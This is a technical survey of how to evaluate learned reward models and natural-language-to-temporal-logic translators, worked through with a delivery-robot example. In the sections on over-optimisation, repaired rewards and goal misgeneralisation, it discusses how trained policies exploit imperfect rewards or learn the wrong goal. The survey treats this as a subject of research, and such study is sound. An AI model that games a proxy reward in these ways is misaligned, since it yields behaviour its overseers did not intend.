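Accuracy on human votes is also a flawed target because it can reward length. A baseline that favours longer answers got 59.8% on hard prompts, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the questions with checkable answers, the same baseline averaged 46%, below chance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on human comparisons predicted the adjusted votes slightly less well, while the correctness scores predicted them as well as before.

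The experiment covered only nine policies, and DPO learned from a fixed set of responses, so the reward models never judged anything the policy wrote during training. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO, which may be why accuracy was a good predictor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark for individual users' preferences is more closely related to downstream results than other benchmarks are.

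### Similar accuracy, different policies

Two studies from 2026 give a less favourable picture. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) examined reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored nearly the same on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on one, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 (split into pairs and without Ties), and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human comparisons.

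Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

One possible explanation is that judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one example, a user feels awful after freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2 it was 20.1% for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. Their fidelity score counts only verdicts that are correct for the right reasons, so it equals accuracy × (1 − spurious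 correctness). The two models' fidelity scores are 70.2% and 56.0%, a difference of 14 points, although their accuracies differ by less than one point.

Across Lai and colleagues' judges, accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures need caution because they rest on only about seven judges, including two that Lai and colleagues had trained to give the right reasons. The judges' accuracies were also close together, and any measure that varies so little is unlikely to show a strong correlation. In addition, one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them.

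Lai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a direct comparison. They trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. The judges had nearly the same accuracy on RewardBench 2 (89.2% and 89.8%), but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7, respectively. The original model, before any judge training, had an accuracy of 82.7%, and the policy trained with it averaged 58.1. Training for correct verdicts alone therefore raised accuracy by 6.5 points but made the resulting policy slightly worse.

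Shang and colleagues tested conventional reward models, which output only a number. They trained each of four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the known intended reward. The table shows four of the 13 reward models. The gains are increases in intended reward and can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 leaderboard | Accuracy on training prompts | Gain, Llama 3B | Gain, Llama 1B | Gain, OLMo 1B | Gain, Qwen 1.7B |
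|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | not listed | 85% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 39.0 | 83% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 78% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

The reward model with the lowest leaderboard score, RM-Gemma-2B, produced larger gains than the highest-scoring one in three of the four language models. The internlm2 reward model was the best of all 13 for OLMo but badly harmed two other language models. A GPT model preferred the Llama 1B policy trained with internlm2 over the untrained version less than 1% of the time. Yet internlm2 was more accurate on the training prompts than seven other reward models, none of which caused a similar collapse.

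Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, with the answers relabelled by ArmoRM, and on the prompts used for training. The correlation between accuracy and gain was negative on RewardBench 2. It was higher on the training prompts, but still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Measuring accuracy on data similar to the training data therefore helps, but not enough to justify choosing a reward model by its accuracy. The same pattern appeared with a different dataset, with a different reward model as the intended reward and with GPT as the judge. But all four language models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

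### Why the order is not enough

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences in reward. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. If the responses the policy produces all get nearly the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

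*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* captures this with reward variance, defined for a prompt x and a policy π as

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²],

where y is a response drawn from π and r̄ is the average reward of such responses. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), averaging the variance over the training prompts. This applies to the intended reward as well as the learned one.

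Suppose the delivery robot currently takes each of three routes a third of the time and never uses the loading bay. One reward model gives the three routes −6, −8 and −10, and another gives them −6, −6.01 and −6.02. Both give the loading bay −60. The two models rank all four routes identically, so they have the same accuracy. But the reward variance is 40,000 times smaller under the second model, and the lower bound on training time is about 34 times higher. If the robot instead used the loading bay for half of its trips, the variance under the second model would be large, and the robot would quickly learn to stop using it. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on the policy being trained, so a benchmark with fixed responses cannot measure it. Best-of-N would select the right route with either model.

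The paper's experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. In some of them, training on a learned reward with higher variance worked better than training on the intended reward.

Shang and colleagues go further and ask which individual errors matter. They analyse a simplified case with a single prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Each response y has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and training changes that score at the rate

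π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average reward. In one of their simulations, translated to the robot, the best route has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre route has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and some bad routes with a reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. V is then 0. The best route's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre route's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The robot soon takes the mediocre route almost every time, and since it hardly tries anything else, it can stay there for very long.

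Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre route −1. V drops to −0.9, the best route's score rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre route's score falls. The robot moves straight to the best route, so the error helps. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The same formula shows that an error has little effect if the policy almost never produces the response, because π(y) is tiny. An error also usually does little harm if the response's reward stays below the policy's average, since training still makes that response rarer. Errors are damaging when they give a bad response the highest reward of all, or give a common bad response a reward above the average.

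Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. It requires some samples from the policy, but generating them takes little compute compared with training. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

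Hand-written rewards can also draw a model towards mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues gave a language model prompts with two checkable constraints and awarded half a point for each one it met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model often learned only that one. Giving a full point only when the model met both could teach it both, but in the hardest of these settings this worked in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. Similarly, a reward that gives the delivery robot separate points for reaching room 12 and for staying off wet floor could teach it to do only one of them.

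### Over-optimisation

Even a reward model with few errors becomes less reliable the harder a system optimises it. The opening example shows this if the planner proposes only some of the 100 routes. Let the routes be worth 0 (the loading bay) to 99 points, and let the planner draw N of them at random. The robot takes the loading bay whenever it is among the N, and otherwise the best route on offer. The average value of its choice is N(100 − N)/(N + 1):

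| Routes proposed (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen route | 49.5 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 0 |

With an accuracy of 98% throughout, the result improves up to nine routes and then gets worse. This rise and fall is called over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its answers. They optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy π and the starting model π₀, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new policy's responses. It is 0 for the starting model and grows as the policy moves away.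 For best-of-N it is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16, which is quite mild optimisation.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and by about 55 the whole gain has disappeared. The proxy score suggests improvement well beyond the peak, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline.

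At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved less than best-of-N and also over-optimised less. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at a similar KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. This supports the penalty less strongly than the theory of Zhu and colleagues would suggest.

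DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the problem to extrapolation beyond the reward model's training data.

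Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The formula assumes that rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so no method can gain more than about σ√(2 log 2M) from the data. Moving a KL distance of K can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so a KL budget much above log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

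Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, with or without noise in the answers. Because the possible gain depends on log M, it grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the possible gain by only 41%. A benchmark that compares two preference-learning methods at a single level of optimisation can be misleading, since one method may be past its peak while the other has not yet reached its own.

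### Where accuracy is an adequate metric

Pairwise accuracy is adequate for choosing a reward model for best-of-N when N is small and the test responses resemble the real candidates. A better measure is the rate at which the model's first choice is right on test items with as many options as the system will have in use. For example, a planner that proposes ten routes needs test items with ten routes. If the intended reward is known, the average reward lost by taking the model's first choice is better still, because it distinguishes a slightly worse route from a very bad one.

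The PPE results support using accuracy to evaluate reward models that choose responses for DPO training, provided that developers look at the weakest category as well as the average. For ranking whole systems, such as chatbots on a leaderboard, individual mistakes matter less, and Frick and colleagues suggest that Spearman correlation may be the better measure.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful only for rejecting bad reward models. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, low accuracy reliably indicated a bad reward model, but high accuracy did not guarantee any gain. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy are additional checks that take little compute, as both need only samples from the policy. Choosing among the remaining candidates requires training the policy in question with each one and scoring the results at several KL distances. The scores must come from something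 other than the reward model used in training, such as the intended reward in a simulated benchmark.

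## When a translated specification is correct

A specification translator produces a formula or a program, which a benchmark can test before any robot acts on it. Most published tests use linear temporal logic (LTL), as in the delivery-robot example.

### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of states with one state per time step. In each state, atomic propositions such as "office" (the robot is in the office) and "wet" (the robot is on wet floor) are either true or false. LTL combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

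- "always A" means that A is true now and at every later step;
- "eventually A" means that A is true now or at some later step;
- "next A" means that A is true at the following step;
- "A until B" means that B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that.

"Until" can express order. For example, *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" as "eventually A, and (not A) until B".

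The instruction "reach the office without crossing wet floor" has at least two plausible translations:

(eventually office) AND (always not wet)

(not wet) until office

The table compares them on four traces, assuming that the last state repeats forever.

| Trace | Eventually office and always not wet | Not wet until office |
|---|---|---|
| dry, dry, office | true | true |
| dry, wet, office | false | false |
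| dry, dry, dry | false | false |
| dry, office, wet | false | true |

The first formula bans wet floor permanently, while the second bans it only until the robot arrives. Only the last trace satisfies one formula and violates the other, so the two would give the same results on a test set without such a trace.

### Valid syntax and exact match

The weakest measure is valid syntax, which only requires that a parser can read the formula. "Always wet" passes, whatever the instruction was.

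In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) measured how far valid syntax and correct meaning can diverge. Their system helps small language models write LTL. It blocks any output that would break the grammar, shows the model similar solved examples and returns parser errors for the model to correct. The full version also puts the grammar in the prompt. They tested it on 70 sentence-formula pairs, counting a translation as correct in meaning if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

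| Model | Alone: valid / correct | Without grammar in prompt: valid / correct | Full system: valid / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% / 68.5% | 97.1% / 78.6% | 98.5% / 74.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% / 31.4% | 92.8% / 64.2% | 92.8% / 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% / 7.1% | 78.5% / 40.0% | 92.8% / 38.5% |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 47.1% / 24.2% | 91.4% / 64.2% | 92.8% / 35.7% |

With the full system, Mistral-7B wrote valid formulas 92.8% of the time but correct ones only 38.5% of the time. Adding the grammar to the prompt never reduced validity, but it made the translations less accurate in meaning for all four models, so choosing between the two versions by valid syntax would have led to the worse translator.

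Exact match has the opposite fault, because it rejects some correct formulas. It accepts a formula only if the text is the same as the reference, apart from details such as spacing, so it rejects "(always not wet) and (eventually office)" if the reference has the two halves in the other order. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given no examples, matched the reference on 21% of test items but had the right meaning on 69%. Exact match also favours models trained on the benchmark's own style of formula. The gap between the two scores was smaller for the best models trained on the paper's dataset.

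### Logical equivalence and test traces

Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them. Software can check this for LTL, even though there are infinitely many traces. It converts formulas into Büchi automata, finite-state machines that accept exactly the traces satisfying a formula. It then searches for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and if there is none, the formulas are equivalent. For the two office formulas, the search would find a trace such as dry, office, wet.

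In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used this check in a benchmark of 1,475 formulas. They generated the formulas at random, turned each into stilted English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the result. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the five models tested, translating 67.7% correctly without examples and 69.0% with them. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested. Sentence length mattered much less, so a benchmark that uses it to measure difficulty may miss what makes translation hard.

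Equivalence gives no partial credit, so a formula that differs from the reference on one unusual kind of trace scores zero, just like one that means the opposite. Equivalence also covers traces that cannot occur in a particular environment. If the robot's trips always end at the office, the two office formulas lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs only when the robot has to drive back, so a benchmark with varied tasks should treat the formulas as different.

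Testing on a finite set of traces is easier, and it works even when the translator's output is a program that no equivalence checker can handle. The result depends on which traces the designers include. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give an example from real software requirements. An operator may override an automatic mode except under two named conditions. GPT-5-mini translated this roughly as

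always ((automatic mode AND neither condition) implies next override allowed).

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. If one of the two conditions holds, the left side is false, and the formula is satisfied even when the system allows the forbidden override. Only a trace containing such an override would reveal the mistake. Six models each translated this requirement five times, and 17% of their formulas were correct, although the best model averaged 83% over all 15 requirements.

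### VLTL-Bench and the cost of grounding

A formula can have the right structure and still refer to the wrong things. VLTL-Bench, which English, Walker and colleagues (2025) present in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, tests this separately. It covers three simulated settings: a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. The benchmark divides the work into four steps:

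- Lifting finds the phrases that stand for atomic propositions and replaces them with placeholders. "Drop off the long chair to the loading dock" becomes "prop 1".
- Translation turns the sentence into a formula.
- Grounding links each placeholder to a condition in the simulated world, such as deliver(bench, loading_dock).
- Verification checks whether the finished formula is true of a given trace.

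The benchmark provides the correct result of each step, so researchers can see where a system goes wrong. Earlier evaluations often tested only lifted sentences or took the grounding as known. The next table shows how systems perform when they are not given the correct grounding. In each cell, the first figure excludes grounding and the second includes it. The last two rows come from a follow-up, *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025).

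| System | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | 41.6% → 35.4% | 40.0% → 38.4% | 37.4% → 26.2% |
| nl2spec | 89.1% → 34.8% | 91.6% → 33.6% | 88.4% → 29.6% |
| NL2TL | 100% → 54.4% | 100% → 60.1% | 100% → 46.2% |
| Lang2LTL | 100% → 59.0% | 100% → 73.6% | 100% → 38.8% |
| GinSign | 100% → 93.4% | 100% → 98.3% | 100% → 95.0% |

The first three systems have no grounding component, so English and colleagues added one by prompting GPT models. That addition accounts for part of the drop. The warehouse is hard because its sentences rarely use the system's own names for objects. For example, "glass for alcoholic beverage" means wine_glass.

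GinSign treats grounding as a choice from a list. A small trained model first picks the action from four to seven options, then picks the objects from those of a type the action accepts. This suggests that the low scores were not inevitable, although GinSign was trained on sentences from the same three settings. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also reports grounding as the main failure of general language models. In its tests, putting five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of valid formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, but raised its rate of equivalent formulas only from 8.3% to 14.7%. Many of the formulas used proposition names that did not exist in the setting.

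The perfect scores in the table's first figures also need some caution, because VLTL-Bench builds all its sentences from 43 templates, and a system trained on these may have just learned the templates. When Bayat and colleagues gave the same templates to Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for them, it translated 69% correctly, or 76% when given examples.

For verification, each sentence comes with one trace that satisfies the reference formula and one that violates it. Both are necessary, because in search and rescue 75.0% of NL2TL's grounded formulas accepted the satisfying trace and 79.4% rejected the violating one, but only 54.4% did both. Two traces are too few to replace comparison with a reference formula, although English and colleagues argue that such traces can. In the office example, the pair could be "dry, dry, office" and "dry, wet, office", and either translation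 would pass.

The warehouse results raise a similar doubt. The best grounding method got every proposition right in only 13% of sentences, yet 46.2% of NL2TL's formulas passed both trace tests. Either some formulas with wrong names passed or the grounding score was too strict.

### When equivalence is not well defined

An equivalence check assumes that both formulas use the same names, which fails for the requirements Aruta and colleagues work with. Their formulas are in ATL\*, a logic that adds an operator for what a group of agents can guarantee. For the delivery robot, "⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ eventually office" means that the robot has a strategy that gets it to the office whatever other agents do. Translators derive the names of agents and propositions from the sentence, so one may write "discharged" where the reference has "patient_discharged". A checker would treat these as unrelated propositions,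 and there is no fixed model of the world to show whether they refer to the same thing. Checking equivalence in ATL\* also takes a lot of computation.

Aruta and colleagues therefore had language models judge whether a translation preserved the meaning of the reference. They tested six judges on 598 translations labelled by two experts. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judges agreed with the experts much less, as measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

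| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample includes many translations chosen because the judges disagreed on them, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary output. Most errors by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were rejections of harmless name changes, which the models were instructed to accept. In the audited cases where both GPT models rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times.

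The choice of judge can change the result of a comparison. GPT-5.4's translations, written with examples in the prompt, scored 86% with Llama as the judge and 63% with GPT-5.4 itself as the judge. The best small model that Aruta and colleagues trained was level with GPT-5.4 when Llama was the judge, but about five points ahead when scores were averaged over all six judges. A benchmark that relies on such a judge needs this kind of audit, even if the judge is good at translating. Where designers can give the translator a fixed list of names, as in VLTL-Bench, they can use an exact equivalence check instead of a judge.

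### From a formula to behaviour

The most practical measure is whether a system that follows the formula does the right thing. Bayat and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that moves between coloured regions. Their software combines the formula's automaton with a simplified model of the vehicle and computes a controller that satisfies the formula by construction. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of the instructions correctly, compared with 67.7% on the benchmark with placeholders, which required no grounding. Of the correct translations that the software supported, 97.3% led to a controller, and all of these controllers satisfied their specifications.

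This confirms that correct formulas are usable, but the experiment did not measure how often incorrect ones cause wrong behaviour, which is what a benchmark user would most like to know. Some wrong formulas do no harm on the tasks tested, such as the office formulas when no trip continues past the office. A correct formula can also lead to failure if the planner is weak or the task is impossible. Tests of behaviour should therefore supplement a check of the formula, because behaviour alone is not enough to identify which component failed.

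### Program contracts and reward code

A program contract has to accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. Suppose a function should return the shortest dry route to a room. The contract "the route ends at the room" is true of every correct result, but it also accepts a route across wet floor. Adding "no step is on wet floor" excludes that route but still allows a detour. A third condition, "no dry route is shorter", excludes that too. A contract can also be too strict, as "the route takes at most five minutes" would be if it rejected a correct program in a large building.

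Many evaluations have tested only whether specifications are sound, not whether they are complete. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) mentions that a tool called SpecGen found sound postconditions, the parts of a contract that must hold after a program runs, for about 72% of its programs. The SpecGen study did not assess whether those postconditions were complete. A postcondition that is always true would count as sound.

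*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests the correctness and completeness of postconditions on 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions is correct if the original method never violates it in the project's tests. A correct set is also complete if every mutant (a copy of the method with a small bug added) violates it. Each method has about 24 mutants on average.

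GPT-5 produced a correct set in 48.3% of attempts and a complete one in 25.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more correct sets (62.9%) but fewer complete ones (20.7%), so the models' ranking depends on whether the benchmark counts missed bugs. In a sample of correct but incomplete sets, 78% of the failures came from specifying too little about the method's return value. The gap between correct and complete was largest when the models saw only the method's description and not its code. A translator working only from a person's instruction is in the same situation.

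Completeness here means catching these particular bugs. Zhang and Zhai found that randomly removing half of the mutants written by a language model changed the average scores by less than 4%, so the result does not depend much on which of these mutants are used. But real bugs may be different. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which generated postconditions caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects.

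A program verifier can prove that code meets its contract, but not that the contract is what anyone wanted. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports on LLM-generated contracts for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. By manual comparison, 106 were equivalent to an expert's. The verifier accepted some programs with postconditions that tests showed to be too weak or too strong. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the results of tests that should fail, it corrected the four contracts that had differed from the expert's.

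Generated reward code needs the same two-sided test. If the intended reward is known, EPIC or STARC can compare the two functions. Comparing the code's text with a reference can't show whether it is correct, since scaling and shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. If the intended reward is not known, designers can check whether the code ranks selected pairs of outcomes correctly. For the delivery robot, the code should score a dry route of 8 minutes above a route of 5 minutes with 2 metres of wet floor, but score that wet route above a dry one of 12 minutes. Code that ignores wet floor fails the first test, and code that forbids crossing it fails the second. Code of the form −(minutes) − w × (wet metres) passes both tests only if w is between 1.5 and 3.5.

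Another test is to train a policy on the code, as in the rollout method. Datasets that pair commands with reward functions also need enough variety. English and colleagues criticise an early one, Cleanup World, for having few atomic propositions and little variation in its sentences.

### Whether a reference formula captures what the person meant

Checking a translation for equivalence to a reference formula is reliable only if the formula means the same as the sentence being translated. In the benchmark of Bayat and colleagues, the formula came first and the sentence was a paraphrase, so a paraphrasing error could give the two different meanings. The researchers inspected the sentences for which all five models' translations were marked wrong, and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, because the benchmark had marked some good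 translations as wrong. It may still contain faulty sentences, because the researchers did not inspect those for which at least one model's translation was marked correct.

When the sentence is written before the formula, an expert has to choose one meaning for it. Andresel and colleagues argue that such translations have no authoritative answer. On a set of 36 difficult sentences, their best system scored 50.0% against the experts' formulas and 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted as correct. Newcomb and Ochoa used their own reference formulas only as guides and judged all 450 generated formulas by hand. Grading by hand allows for different valid formulas, but it is slow and the score depends on the graders.

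A perfect translation of a sentence can still differ from what the person wants. Suppose the robot's owner says "keep off the wet floor" and the reference formula is "always not wet". A translator that produces this formula gets full marks for equivalence, but in the earlier case of the 12-minute dry route, the robot that obeys it has a regret of 3. No other reference formula in the same logic would fully solve the problem.

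A benchmark depends less on wording if its designers establish the intended meaning before anyone writes the sentence, as Williams and colleagues did with their before-and-after pictures. Designers of a simulated benchmark can similarly start from an intended reward, have people write instructions for it, and report the regret of the resulting behaviour next to the equivalence score. If a translation had both a high equivalence score and high regret, that would point to a fault in the reference, the sentence or the formal language, provided the planner carried out the formula correctly.

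## Generalisation to new environments, tasks and people

Suppose the delivery robot learns in a building where the floors are always dry. Every comparison is between two dry routes, so the weight w on wet floor has no effect on the owner's answers. The learned reward −t, where t is the time in minutes, ranks every pair correctly, but so would −t − 2m or even −t + 5m, where m is the metres of wet floor crossed.

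The robot then moves to a new building with two routes. One takes 4 minutes and crosses 3 metres of wet floor, so its intended reward is −4 − 2 × 3 = −10. The other takes 6 minutes and stays dry, so its reward is −6. The robot takes the wet route and has a regret of 4, even though its comparison accuracy in the first building was 100%.

### What can change

A test in a second building reveals this error only if that building has wet floors. Designers therefore need to decide which changes they are testing.

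| What changes | Delivery-robot example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Trips start at the loading bay instead of the lobby | The robot enters corridors that no comparison covered |
| Dynamics | Worn wheels slow the robot down on slopes | The reward still applies, but the old policy picks slow routes |
| Features | The new building has a room where people sleep | The learned reward has no term for noise |
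| Prompts or instructions | "Take this up to Anna" | The system links the words to the wrong place |
| The policy that produces the options | A better planner proposes unusual routes | The reward model has never learned about such routes |
| The person | A new owner hardly minds wheel marks | The learned reward is accurate, but for someone else |

Some earlier results illustrate these shifts. On VLTL-Bench, translators that produced perfect formulas failed when they had to ground them. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, reward models did worse when the policy came from a different lineage than their own.

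Unlike the other changes, a change of person alters the intended reward itself. If the new owner has w = 0.5, the wet route in the new building is worth −5.5 and the dry route is still worth −6. A robot that had learned w = 2 perfectly from the first owner would choose the dry route, which is worse for the new owner.

### Separating a wrong reward from a wrong policy

A robot that does badly in a new building may have learned the wrong reward, or it may have a good reward and a policy that cannot cope with the change. The following protocol separates the two:

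1. Freeze the learned reward, so that it receives no more answers.
2. Train a fresh policy on it in the new environment.
3. Train another fresh policy there on the intended reward, with the same algorithm and amount of training.
4. Score both policies, and the original one, with the intended reward.

Suppose the new building also has a dry route that takes 9 minutes. The table compares the robot that learned −t with a robot that learned the correct reward but memorised the turns of its old building.

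| Robot | Original policy | Fresh policy, learned reward | Fresh policy, intended reward | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned −t | −10 | −10 | −6 | Reward |
| Memorised turns | −9 | −6 | −6 | Policy |

If the policy trained on the intended reward also does badly, the training algorithm is probably too weak for the environment, and the test provides little information about the learned reward. Where a planner can compute the best behaviour exactly, designers can skip training a policy. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) did this for simulated driving, comparing the best trajectory under the learned reward with the best one under the true reward in each test environment.

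The protocol needs a control run in the original environment, because a learned reward can fail there too. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated preferences for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, with the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened the performance of new policies trained on the same reward. Nearly all the clips compared in a run of 8 million training steps showed good running, while those in a run of 1 million steps covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward models from long runs had learned too little about bad running to guide a policy starting from scratch.

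They also tested a small two-room world in which the agent should stay in one room. With a single neural network as the reward model, some fresh policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks removed these failures but hardly affected the original policies, so testing only the original policies would not have shown the benefit.

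The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that fresh policies trained on repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the fresh policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. A benchmark should therefore retrain policies for several durations, for the same reason that it should measure over-optimisation at several KL distances.

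### Measuring the gap

The generalisation gap is the drop in performance between the conditions a method learned in and new ones. Measured in returns, it is

J_old(π) − J_new(π).

Here π stands for whatever policy the method uses in each environment, whether carried over or retrained. This difference mixes the method's mistakes with the difficulty of the new environment. Suppose the best route in the dry building takes 5 minutes and the robot takes it. Its return falls from −5 there to −10 in the new building, a gap of 5. But the best possible return also falls, from −5 to −6, so the new building accounts for 1 point of the gap and the increase in regret for the other 4. In general,

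gap in return = drop in the best possible return + increase in regret.

Comparing regret removes the first term, but a regret of 4 may be large in one building and trivial in another. Normalised regret divides it by the difference between the best policy and a random one:

(J\* − J(π)) / (J\* − J_random).

Normalised regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy that does only as well as random choice. A robot that chose between the 4-minute and 6-minute routes by tossing a coin would average −8, a regret of 2. The robot that learned −t has a regret of 4, so its normalised regret is 4 / 2 = 2, twice that of tossing a coin.

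Averages over environments can hide such failures. Suppose the robot has a regret of 4 in five of a benchmark's 100 buildings and 0 in the rest. Its average regret is 0.2, but its worst-case regret is 4. The average depends on how many buildings with wet shortcuts the designers happened to include, while the worst case can depend on a single odd building. It is more informative to report both, along with a separate average for the buildings where a plausible but wrong reward would change the robot's behaviour.

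### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward was correct throughout training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that has learned the wrong goal still runs to the corner.

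They call a maze distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is suboptimal for the true one, and non-distinguishing otherwise. For the delivery robot, with −t as the wrong goal, the building with the wet shortcut is distinguishing and the dry building is non-distinguishing.

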